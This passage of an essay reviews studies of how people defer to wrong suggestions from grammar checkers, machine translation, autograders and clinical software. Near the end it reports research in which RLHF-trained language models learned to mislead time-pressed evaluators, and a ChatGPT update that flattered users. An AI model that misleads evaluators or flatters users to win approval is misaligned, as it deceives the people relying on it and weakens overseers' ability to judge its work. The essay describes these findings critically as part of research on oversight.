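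Han and colleagues also tested highlights on text that players could read. In their game, players saw French speech translated into English and could spend points to replace sentences they doubted. Fifteen players saw highlights, 15 saw a transcript of the French, and 15 had no help. A program then used the finished passages to answer questions. It answered 70% correctly when players had highlights and 65% when they had no help, but the average score was lower with highlights (38.5 points) than with no help (46.9). Players tended to replace whatever the tool had highlighted, including sentences that didn't affect the answer.

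That habit would be reasonable if a replacement were easy to get and an error dangerous. But a patient who called the hospital about every coloured phrase might soon stop calling. The highlights were also probably better than an ordinary tool's would be, because the program that made them could compare the translation with a correct English text. Transcripts appeared to help people with intermediate French, who averaged 56.7 points with them and 30.0 without help, but not people with only basic French, who averaged 34.0 with them and 39.6 without help. Each group had only four to six people, so these figures are only suggestive.

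Another approach is a program that compares a text with its translation and reports the differences to someone who reads only one of the languages. Oksanen trained such a checker for a manufacturer's technical expert who reads English and has to approve manuals in many languages. It caught most of the planted errors but was weak on changed units of measurement. On real Finnish translations, most of its alerts were false alarms caused by ordinary differences in wording between the languages. An expert who can't read Finnish can't tell which alerts are false, and would have to send all of them to someone who reads Finnish.

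## Error rates and user behaviour in tools already in use

If people accept four in five wrong suggestions, a tool that is wrong half the time leaves them with 40 errors per 100 suggestions, while one that is wrong 5% of the time leaves them with 4. Most of the experiments used error rates closer to the first tool's. Estimating the harm that real tools do requires grading a sample of their output.

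### How often writing feedback is wrong

In one study of Grammarly, a popular writing checker, researchers judged 78.86% of 1,136 flags accurate. In another, the figure was 66%. The engineer, whose break-even point is 75%, should accept every flag at the first rate and reject every flag at the second. Few users would know which rate better fits their own writing.

These figures leave out the errors that the tools missed. Ranalli and Yamashita (2022), in *Automated written corrective feedback*, ran Grammarly and a Microsoft checker on the same student texts. Grammarly flagged ten times as many of the error types that second-language writers commonly make, so the Microsoft checker must have missed many errors.

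Language models also comment on argument, structure and sources, where their mistakes take a different form. *Stretching AI's reach* (Lo, Wong and colleagues, 2025) audited a feedback system that a Hong Kong university had built on GPT-4 Turbo. The system commented on 37 students' drafts of a 1,500-word report under nine headings, such as the introduction, tone and referencing. Two of the researchers compared all 333 comments with the drafts and judged 46 (13.8%) inaccurate. Typically, the system had missed a problem and praised the draft for something it lacked, such as consistently formatted citations.

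Of the 46 inaccurate comments, 29 were about referencing. Each draft received one comment per heading, so 78% of the referencing comments were inaccurate (29 of 37), compared with 6% of the other comments (17 of 296). A student who knew this could ignore the referencing comments, check the citations against a style guide and accept the other comments.

The prompt described top-quality work under each heading, and the wrong comments often repeated that description almost word for word. The description for referencing said that all citations were formatted accurately, and the system gave much the same comment to a student whose citations contained errors. This repetition may also make wrong comments more convincing. One of the six students Lo and colleagues interviewed called the feedback "very specific" and later vague. The researchers concluded that by "specific" she meant it followed the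 marking criteria. A comment copied from the criteria would seem specific in that sense even if it were wrong.

The overall accuracy of 86% probably makes the feedback seem more useful than it was. Well over half of the comments gave no example from the draft, and general advice, such as "vary your sentence structure more", is hard to get wrong. But GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones are probably better at detecting a missing reference list.

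### How often translated discharge instructions are wrong

*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested Google Translate on 647 sentences from 100 sets of discharge instructions that emergency doctors had written for patients. The sample deliberately included many instructions with medication changes. Bilingual translators translated the output back into English for clinicians to judge. The Spanish was accurate for 92% of sentences and the Chinese for 81%. Inaccurate translations could have caused significant harm in 15 Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese ones (8%).

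One of the worst translation errors was in an instruction to a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. "Hold" here means "stop taking", but the Chinese translation meant "keep taking". The Spanish translation had a similar error. Clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening.

A rate of 8% per sentence implies a much higher rate per patient, because the sheets averaged six or seven sentences. If the 50 potentially harmful Chinese sentences were scattered at random, they would have affected about 40 of the 100 sheets. The true number could be lower, since a badly written sheet may contain several such sentences.

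Sentences about medication did worse than average in Chinese, with 21 of 82 inaccurate and 13 potentially harmful. Even if only the potentially harmful sentences count as wrong, 84% were right, well below the doctor's 97% threshold for a dose.

Clinicians who knew no Chinese could still have prevented some of these errors by proofreading their English. Google Translate mistranslated 18 of the 44 sentences that contained spelling or grammar mistakes in English (41%), compared with 107 of the other 603 (18%). One clinician had typed "low back stain" instead of "low back strain", and Google Translate translated this literally, as a spot on the patient's back. An English reader would have guessed what the clinician meant, but a patient who had only the Chinese could not.

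Machine translation has improved since then. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, but did less well in Russian. At 90% per sentence, about half of all sheets of this length would contain an inaccurate sentence if errors fell at random, although most errors would be harmless.

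According to *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, many hospitals have no way to provide written translations, so emergency staff turn to Google Translate. Khoong told Kurtzman, who covered the 2019 study for the University of California, that the program is "more accurate than a lot of clinicians believe" and more useful than giving patients nothing.

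That seems right for the average sheet, but less so for the patient with the kidney medicine. A patient who receives only English knows they haven't understood it and may ask someone, but one who reads a clear instruction in Chinese to keep taking the medicine has no reason to ask. Khoong and colleagues recommend giving patients the English as well, with a warning that the translation was done by machine. The warning alone may have little effect, but the English would let a bilingual relative or pharmacist find the mistake.

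### Pupils who received wrong verdicts

Dey and colleagues recorded a feedback program's error rate in American science classes and also what pupils did about the errors, which an audit would not show. The eighth-grade pupils, aged about 13, experimented with a virtual roller coaster and wrote essays about how height, mass and energy were related. The program put a green tick beside each of six ideas it found in an essay and an orange question mark beside each one it didn't find. Pupils then revised their essays and resubmitted them. They knew that the feedback might be wrong.

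The researchers graded the program's verdicts on 60 essays and compared each essay with its revision. The table relabels the paper's "false positives" as misses and its "false negatives" as false alarms. The counts of correct verdicts are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Program's verdict | What the essay contained | Verdicts | Pupils revised that idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea present | Idea present | 188 | Not reported |
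| Idea present | Idea missing (a miss) | 67 | 15 (22%) |
| Idea missing | Idea missing | 81 | About 58 (72%) |
| Idea missing | Idea present (a false alarm) | 24 | 22 (92%) |

Dey and colleagues stress that the program made nearly three times as many misses as false alarms. But it gave far more ticks than question marks, so the two symbols were about equally reliable for a pupil looking at the chart. About 26% of the ticks were wrong (67 of 255), as were 23% of the question marks (24 of 105). The misses matter more as a share of the ideas that were really missing from the essays, because the program overlooked 45% of them (67 of 148).

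Pupils acted on false alarms about 20 percentage points more often than on correct question marks, although with only 24 false alarms the true difference could easily be close to zero. One likely explanation is that false alarms are easier to act on. Pupils who have already explained that a higher drop gives the car more energy can reword their explanation, whereas those who left the idea out may not know it.

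The 92% is also far higher than the rate in the laboratory spell-checker experiment, where at most about a quarter of false alarms led people to misspell a correct word. But rewording a correct idea does much less damage than misspelling a word, and pupils had another reason to revise, because the program would assess the essay again. Even a pupil who was sure the idea was there might have reworded it until the program detected it. Pupils probably made some of these 22 revisions to get the idea detected, rather than because they believed the feedback.

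Many of the pupils behind the 52 unrevised misses would have left the gap there without any feedback, so these misses also can't all be counted as deference. The pupils had left the idea out before they saw a tick, and the tick gave them no reason to add it. To measure the ticks' effect, researchers would need a group of pupils who revised their essays without feedback. If those pupils filled 22% of the same gaps, the wrong ticks would have had no effect. If they filled 50%, the ticks would have discouraged more than half of the revisions pupils would otherwise have made.

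Even the 15 revisions after a miss may not mean pupils caught the program's mistake. Nearly all the pupils revised something, and some may have filled a gap while working on a neighbouring idea. Comparing the 22% with how often pupils revised the 188 ideas that really were present would help settle this.

The chart's "My Confidence" column did not prevent these responses, but every pupil saw it, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Dey and colleagues also don't report whether the column showed lower confidence for the wrong verdicts. Pupils who left more of their misses unrevised scored slightly lower on a later physics test, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only 34 pupils had the data needed for the analysis.

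### A wrong mark beside the right answer

*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* studied students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. The students read short pieces of Python code and explained in plain English what the code did, and an automatic grader marked each explanation right or wrong. The grader was about 87% accurate, roughly as good as the course's teaching assistants. Whatever the mark, students also saw model answers and sometimes a diagram of the code, which gave them more to check the grader's verdict against.

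Li, Hsu and colleagues studied 36 students who completed an online survey alone and 29 who talked to an interviewer as they worked. To produce enough mistakes, the researchers always marked two of the problems right and two wrong. Students later answered slightly altered versions of the same problems, for instance with "less than" changed to "greater than". The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often students answered the altered problem correctly, adjusted for differences between students and questions.

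| First answer | Mark | Correct later, survey | Correct later, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Wrong | Right (a miss) | 16.3% | 28.8% |
| Right | Right | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Right | Wrong (a false alarm) | 36.3% | 61.7% |

Misses, where the grader marked a wrong answer right, harmed learning in both settings. Students often repeated the same mistake on the altered problem, partly because they hadn't realised they had made it. When the grader marked a wrong answer wrong, about three in four students accepted this. After a miss, only 37% of those in interviews and 20% of those in the survey recognised the mistake, although the model answers were on the screen.

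Some students had stopped reading the feedback. One said that they don't usually look at the model answers after being marked right. But even among students who spent the same time on the feedback, those the grader had marked right were less likely to admit a mistake. Many said that their answer was "similar" to the model answer when it meant something different. This is better evidence of deference than the pupils' unrevised essays, because the students saw contrary evidence and interpreted it to fit the mark. It comes close to automation bias in the narrow sense that Jovchevski and colleagues prefer, at least for students who could understand the model answers.

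One student, who got every problem wrong, admitted to not knowing enough to tell whether the grader was right, and so agreed with it by default. Recognising a grading error would probably not have helped much, because the model answers meant little to someone with such a weak grasp of Python.

Stronger students were not better protected from misses. In the survey, those who expected an A recognised a miss 18% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest, perhaps because a tick confirmed what they already believed. Misses also reduced their later accuracy more, from 45% to 19%, compared with a fall from 24% to 11% for weaker students. The comparison between the groups is uncertain because there were few weaker students and they had less accuracy to lose.

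False alarms had a less consistent effect. Students in interviews recovered almost completely, possibly because they had to explain why they thought their answer was right or wrong. When students got the later problem wrong after a false alarm, they nearly always understood the code but had changed their wording for the worse. For example, one student gave a correct answer that mentioned the list the code used, but concluded after the false alarm that this detail was unnecessary. The course required it, and the student later lost a mark for leaving out the same kind of detail.

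Li and colleagues recommend that courses focused mainly on learning tolerate more false alarms to reduce misses, since misses leave misunderstandings in place. The instructors had done the opposite because students complained about false alarms. The students estimated that the grader marked right answers wrong about a third of the time and wrong answers right only about a tenth of the time, so they were watching for the mistake they would have resented more.

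The recommendation to accept more false alarms makes sense for students who discuss their answers with someone. It is less convincing for students working alone, as most do with homework. In the survey, a false alarm lowered later accuracy by 31 points, and a miss lowered it by 21. The false-alarm figure comes from only 19 cases, but it gives little support for the recommendation.

### Why students reject feedback

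Doubting a tool's corrections doesn't help much if the user never checks them. Koltovskaia (2020), in *Student engagement with automated written corrective feedback (AWCF) provided by Grammarly*, recorded the screens of two college students writing in English as a second language, then interviewed them about what they had done. One accepted Grammarly's corrections blindly. The other questioned them but did little to find out whether they were accurate. Both made a moderate number of changes to their drafts. An interview alone might have made the second student seem careful. Two students are too few to show how common either habit is.

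In *Unpacking the Rejection of L2 Students Toward ChatGPT-Generated Feedback* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues asked 45 computing students in Macao to write a 250-word essay in English, get feedback on it from ChatGPT-3.5 and respond to each comment in writing. The students rejected 45.9% of the comments.

The students' reasons suggest that most of the 167 rejections did not come from healthy scepticism. In only 41, about a quarter, did the student object that ChatGPT had misunderstood the essay or raised something irrelevant. In 33 cases the comment was too general, for instance because it mentioned unclear sentences without identifying them. In 24 there was too much feedback to deal with, and in 21 it was unclear or lacked examples. Another 18 came from students who felt the advice didn't suit their level of English. One agreed that the language should be better but said there was little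 they could do about it "because of my weak English skills".

These students often rejected advice they believed was right. One agreed that the essay needed more detail but had reached the word limit. Others had information ChatGPT lacked, such as a teacher's rule about how many sentences each paragraph should have.

The "rejection rates" are also misleading. The paper reports 58.7% for comments on content and 41.3% for comments on form, such as grammar and vocabulary, but these are shares of the 167 rejections, 98 of which concerned content and 69 form. Content made up 58.8% of all comments, so students rejected both kinds at about the same rate, roughly 46%.

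*L2 students' barriers in engaging with form and content-focused AI-generated feedback* (Ziqi, Xinhua and colleagues, 2026) appears to analyse the same 45 students but counts their responses differently. By its count, students rejected 38% of the comments, arguing with 22% and ignoring 16%. They did accept comments on form more often than comments on content, at 68.1% compared with 58.6%. If the students are the same, the different definition of rejection changed the overall rate by 8 points and created the difference between the two kinds of comment.

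Translation students were slightly more accepting. In *Navigating AI feedback in translation training* (Chen and Lou, 2026), 78 students accepted or rejected ChatGPT-3.5's suggestions for their own translations and explained each decision immediately. They accepted 68.2% on average, and nobody accepted or rejected everything. Acceptance was highest for technical and news texts and lowest for literary and tourism texts. Within each level of study, students with better language skills were more selective.

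Some users accepted a suggestion because it settled something they were unsure of. This is clear deference, though it may have been sensible. Others rejected suggestions to avoid risk in texts where a mistake would be serious. This fits the acceptance rule, under which users should be more willing to reject suggestions when a wrong one does more harm.

### What an acceptance or override rate leaves out

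None of these three papers sorts the accepted and rejected suggestions by whether they were right. A student who rejected 46% of comments could have rejected mainly bad ones, mainly good ones, or a random selection. The pupils with the roller-coaster essays acted on 76% of the question marks, which would have seemed sensibly selective if the suggestions had not been graded. The researchers found through grading that the pupils had acted on nearly all of the false alarms.

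Hospitals face the same problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about dangerous doses or drug combinations. A doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, and the software records the choice. Suppose doctors at each of three hospitals receive 1,000 alerts and override 900 of them. An alert is right if it should have made the doctor change the prescription.

| Hospital | Right alerts followed | Right alerts overridden | False alarms followed | False alarms overridden |
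|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| B | 50 | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 | 800 |

The override rate is 90% in all three hospitals. In hospital A, the doctors made no mistakes, and the software needs fixing because it gives nine false alarms for every useful warning. In hospital B, the doctors followed a tenth of the correct alerts and a tenth of the false alarms, so they might as well have chosen at random. In hospital C, they overrode every correct alert. A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell whether the problem was with the software or the doctors.

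Someone therefore has to judge the alerts, though a sample is enough. Suppose doctors at a fourth hospital with the same rate overrode 900 alerts and followed 100. Reviewers grade 100 of the overridden alerts and all 100 that were followed, and find that 5 of the overrides were mistakes and 60 of the followed alerts were right. At that 5% error rate, about 45 of the 900 overrides were mistakes, so the doctors ignored about 45 of the roughly 105 alerts they should have followed, or 43%.

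The reviewers also need to ask whether the doctor should have acted, not just whether the alert was true. A doctor can be right to override a warning about a real drug interaction if they have already lowered the dose and arranged blood tests. An alert may also name the wrong danger but lead the doctor to notice a real one.

Alert records don't include misses, because a dangerous prescription that triggers no warning leaves nothing to accept or override. To find misses, reviewers have to examine prescriptions that the software passed, just as Dey and colleagues had to read the essays to find the ideas the program had wrongly ticked.

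Writing and translation tools that count how often users click "accept" record the same click from a professional editor, who can judge whether a verb is correct, and from a user who can't. A high count could therefore mean that the suggestions are good or that users can't tell whether they are. This ambiguity matters more if a developer treats the clicks as evidence of correctness when training the next version.

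## How accepted errors spread

If the engineer accepts a wrong verb, it usually spoils only one sentence. But some accepted errors lead to more corrections in the same document, reach people who act on them, or change how the user judges later cases. They can also end up in the text and click records that developers use to train the next system. The evidence for these effects ranges from controlled experiments to single news reports.

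### One correction leads to another

The researchers who tested Word's grammar checker on a business letter also give the example "Multiple regression was run". Multiple regression is a statistical method that relates one outcome to several factors, so the sentence describes a single analysis. Word underlined "regression" and suggested "regressions". Once the user accepted that change, Word underlined "was" and suggested "were". The result, "Multiple regressions were run", is grammatical but means that someone ran several analyses.

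The first suggestion was a false alarm, but the second was correct for the sentence as it then stood, and a user who looked up the rule on verb agreement would have confirmed it. Accepting the second suggestion also removed the last visible sign of the error, because "Multiple regressions was run" might have made a reader stop.

This single example shows how the process works but not how often it happens. The engineer knows how many analyses they ran, so they could catch the mistake despite weak English, while a copy-editor with perfect English probably couldn't.

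Chatbots give errors more chances to build on one another. In *Translation in the Hands of Many*, a paper on ordinary users of machine translation, Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025) name cascading errors across several requests as a new kind of failure. If the doctor has a chatbot translate a discharge sheet into Chinese and then asks it to shorten the translation, a wrong dose in the translation will probably be in the shorter version too.

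### Errors that reach other people

In October 2017 The Guardian reported that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian building worker over a Facebook post. He had posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". The police released him after a few hours, when they realised the mistake. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

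The police could easily have found someone who read Arabic, so this was closer to negligence than to the position of a doctor with no interpreter. An asylum seeker may have no one to check a translation. In 2023, Rest of World reported that an American court had rejected a Pashto-speaking Afghan refugee's claim because her written application didn't match her interviews. She had said that she went through an event alone, but the application suggested that others were with her. A translator who later reviewed the documents found that an automatic translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

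That error was much harder to suspect than "attack them". The English was fluent, and a contradiction between two accounts makes the applicant look dishonest.

Medical researchers have documented dangerous translations better than resulting injuries to patients. Savoldi and colleagues warn of life-threatening errors, citing *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, which tested standard phrases in seven languages. Google Translate turned ibuprofen into an "anti-tank missile" in Armenian, and turned a warning to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, into a warning to stop eating soybeans in Chinese.

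Anyone would question an instruction that mentioned a missile, but a patient who read that their soybean level was too high might well give up soybeans and keep taking a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The study evaluated phrases and did not follow patients, so it measures potential harm, as does the audit by Khoong and colleagues.

In both the arrest and the asylum case, someone found the error only after it had caused harm, and only because they could read the original and had a reason to check it.

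### Repeating the mistake after the AI has gone

People can also keep making an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a made-up disease. Participants classified images of tissue containing dark and light cells as positive or negative according to which colour was more common. For some participants, a simulated AI labelled the samples. It was right except on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which it always got wrong. In the second and third experiments, these participants then classified samples without the AI.

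The same researchers repeated the test in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the paper's last experiment, the AI was wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. Some participants read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

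| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second | No AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| 2023, third | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, third | AI, then no AI | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third | AI with a warning, then no AI | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third | No AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

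In the second 2023 experiment, people who had used the AI made more than three times as many of these errors afterwards as people who had never used it. They also extended the bias to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI classified 74% of these samples in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 53% for people who hadn't used it yet. Yet 81% of participants in that experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

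Vicente and Matute's experiments don't test their claim that biased advice can influence people "in the long term". The 2026 versions took about 13 or 14 minutes, so the AI had been off for only a few minutes by the end. The errors had already fallen by about half in the second 2023 experiment, although they hardly fell in the third.

These participants could also check the advice against the picture, as their low error rates without AI show. How often users who cannot check the advice would later repeat its errors depends on whether they ever do the task alone. The doctor will never write Chinese, so the AI's errors cannot distort any later judgement. The engineer writes English every day and could learn a false rule from the grammar checker, much as programming students repeated mistakes that an automatic grader had marked correct.

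The 2026 experiments give mixed evidence on warnings. In the second experiment, people who had read the general warning misclassified about 14% of the misleading samples when they later worked without the AI, compared with 28% of those who had not read it. In the third, the warning made little difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that it still reduced the inherited bias, because afterwards only the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so that experiment alone is weak evidence that the warning reduced the bias. Neither experiment provides evidence that the warning stopped people from extending the bias to the ambiguous samples.

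The wording of an accuracy figure may also matter. In the first 2026 experiment, students misclassified 13% of the misleading samples while using the AI if they had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had read neither. Only the gap between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only in the later part of the AI phase.

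Bias can also build up gradually. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw an AI's answer, which was "more sad" about 65% of the time, although only half of the sets were. Participants chose "more sad" for 51% of the sets in the first block with the AI and 61% in the last. They answered before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, so they were not simply copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

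The AI was part of the task throughout, so this result does not show that the bias lasts. Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments comes closer to showing this. They showed people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of them white men. After the pictures were gone, participants were more likely than before to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such change.

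People can learn good habits the same way. In a task about moving dots, practising with an accurate algorithm cut participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. The accurate and biased algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less, which gave them less reason to correct for it.

The exact replications that Vicente and Matute cite are all from their own group, so an independent one is desirable. Collins, in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, fears that too many experiments of this kind are too expensive to replicate. That concern hardly applies here, because paying all 243 participants in the last experiment £1.30 each costs about £316. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) included a successful replication with twice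 as many people in each group, but it measured their answers while the AI's biased advice was available.

There is little evidence from real work, and it is mixed. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found no such change among human forecasters. Before ChatGPT's release, the way forecasters' errors varied by topic closely matched the pattern in language models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. If forecasters had adopted the models' errors since then, the correlation should have stayed high, but it fell to −0.28.

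This may only mean that the forecasters faced different questions after ChatGPT appeared, as the paper acknowledges. Forecasters also eventually learn what happened, so they have a chance to unlearn a bias, which the engineer seldom has.

### Machine translation in small-language Wikipedias

Anyone can add a page to Wikipedia, including in a language they can't read. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. These rough figures measure how much text is machine-translated, not how much is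 wrong.

Wikimedia's language committee decided in September 2025 to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia because its quality was so poor. According to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, about 60,000 people speak the language, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Translation tools had frequently produced nonsense, which the one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete. An edition written mostly by people who don't speak its language relies on someone like this administrator to catch nearly all its errors.

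Much of the machine-translated text elsewhere on the web probably has little to do with deference. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson et al., 2024) reports that machine translations make up most of the translated text online in languages with little digital text. Some of it appears to be poor English content that website owners translated into many languages to earn advertising money. The owners don't need to trust the translations, but developers who collect text from the web will still pick them up.

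Experiments show that such text makes worse training material. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) trained small language models on English that software had translated from 24 other languages. These models were worse at predicting native writers' text and at judging which sentences are acceptable. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) reports that Arabic models also did worse after training on articles that bots had generated or translated from templates.

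Researchers have measured parts of the loop that would carry errors from a Wikipedia page into a model and back onto another page, but none of this work traces a particular false statement all the way round. That errors complete the loop is an inference, though a reasonable one for languages like Greenlandic, where a developer has little other text to dilute them.

Machine translation could also corrupt the tests meant to catch errors. Flores, a common benchmark for translation systems, consists of Wikipedia sentences with translations into many languages. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) replaced those translations with ones from GPT-4o-mini. Most of the systems tested then scored higher, and their ranking sometimes changed. Such a benchmark would reward a system for matching another machine's choices, including its mistakes.

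Large Wikipedia editions have more people to check articles. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* (2026) describes how editors dealt with the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate articles with AI. Its job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, although its founder told 404 Media there was no fixed quota. One draft cited a page of a book for the origins of a French noble family, but Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the page and found that it didn't mention them.

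The translation was fluent, but Lebleu caught the error by checking the source. The editors then decided to block any of the association's translators who made another such error after four warnings within six months. The association said it would have a second language model compare each translation with the original, in addition to human review. This check will add little if both models make the same mistakes.

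On Wikipedia's *Help talk:Translation/Machine translation errors* (2025), an editor called Mathglot argues that gibberish is less dangerous than English that is "beautiful, but happens to be factually wrong", because anyone can spot gibberish. Asked for examples, one editor looked at translations from Finnish and found them good, and another reported that errors in translations from Polish had become tiny.

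Mathglot would still bar people from using machine translation if they cannot read the original. Under the existing rules, other editors have to find the mistakes after publication, and few of them check sources in foreign languages. A ban would move the check before publication, but it would also block many translations that would have been fine.

### When acceptance counts as approval

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This works well if people approve of correct answers more often than wrong ones. If they can't tell which answers are correct, they will judge them on other qualities, such as tone or length.

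Suppose a developer tests two versions of the engineer's grammar checker on users who cannot verify its suggestions. The first is right 80% of the time and words its suggestions plainly, and users accept 70% of them, whether right or wrong. The second is right 70% of the time but gives confident reasons, and users accept 85%. A developer who judges by acceptance rate will choose the second. If accepting a right correction gains users 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses them 3, as before, 100 suggestions from the first version leave users 14 points better off, and 100 from the second leave them 17 points worse off.

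In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on a reward meant to reflect human approval, then had people judge the models' answers under time limits. The training did not make the models better at answering questions about long passages or at writing programs, but the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

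The researchers also tried rewarding a model only for correct work. It became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Its explanations on the question-answering task were unconvincing, so evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. A developer who relied on evaluators' approval could have passed over the more accurate model.

Those models are now old, but the problem has since appeared in a product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company attributed the flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. This is a single case, and it concerned agreeableness more than factual errors.

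Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces suggests why approval from users who cannot verify corrections is especially risky. They trained an image classifier on sets of labels that differed in accuracy. In every set, 53% of the labels were "more sad", instead of 50%.

| Labels used in training | Labels that were correct | Classifier's answers that were "more sad" |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all correct | 97% | 53% |
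| Participants' own answers | 63% | 65% |
| Random | 50% | 100% |

The classifier could predict nearly every label from the faces when the labels were accurate, but when they were random, the faces didn't help, so the best it could do was give the more common answer every time. Clicks from users who can't judge a correction resemble the random labels. Training a system on these clicks could turn a slight preference for confident wording into a strong habit, although a chatbot is far more complicated than this classifier.

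*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a wider loop, in which biased output shapes people's decisions and those decisions enter the next model's training data. It cites hiring experiments in which people matched a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly. As with Wikipedia, this account combines separate findings and does not measure the whole loop.

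Developers can avoid some of the problem by giving more weight to the judgments of people who can check the output than to users' clicks.

### Doctors checking an AI's prescriptions

In a Utah pilot, doctors check the prescriptions an AI issues. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the state had approved the pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a wrong choice can do. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, then check a weekly sample.

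Only the first stage can stop an error before it reaches the patient. By the second stage, the patient may have been using the wrong cream for days, though the doctor can still call them. A weekly sample leaves most prescriptions unreviewed and mainly shows whether the error rate is rising.

The early stages are also too short to rule out less common errors. If 1 prescription in 100 were wrong, the first 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no errors. Reviewing all 500 would almost certainly turn up at least one. But if 1 in 1,000 were wrong, even all 500 would have a 61% chance of containing none.

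Suppose the AI later treats 400 patients a week, 1% of its prescriptions are wrong, and doctors review 40 prescriptions a week. They would find an error about once every two and a half weeks, by which time about ten patients would have received a wrong prescription. That may be acceptable for acne cream but would not be for blood thinners.

The reviewers can also miss errors. A doctor approving a finished prescription sees the AI's choice first, and in the skin-disease experiment, seeing it first made doctors defer more. Having reviewers choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice would help show whether they were really checking. Reviewers may also be missing the same information as the AI. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, a doctor who reads only what she told the AI won't know to avoid a retinoid cream either.

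Even so, the doctors' verdicts would be much better training data than patients' ratings. Acne often clears up by itself, and a patient whose skin improves will probably give the AI a good rating whether or not it chose the right cream.
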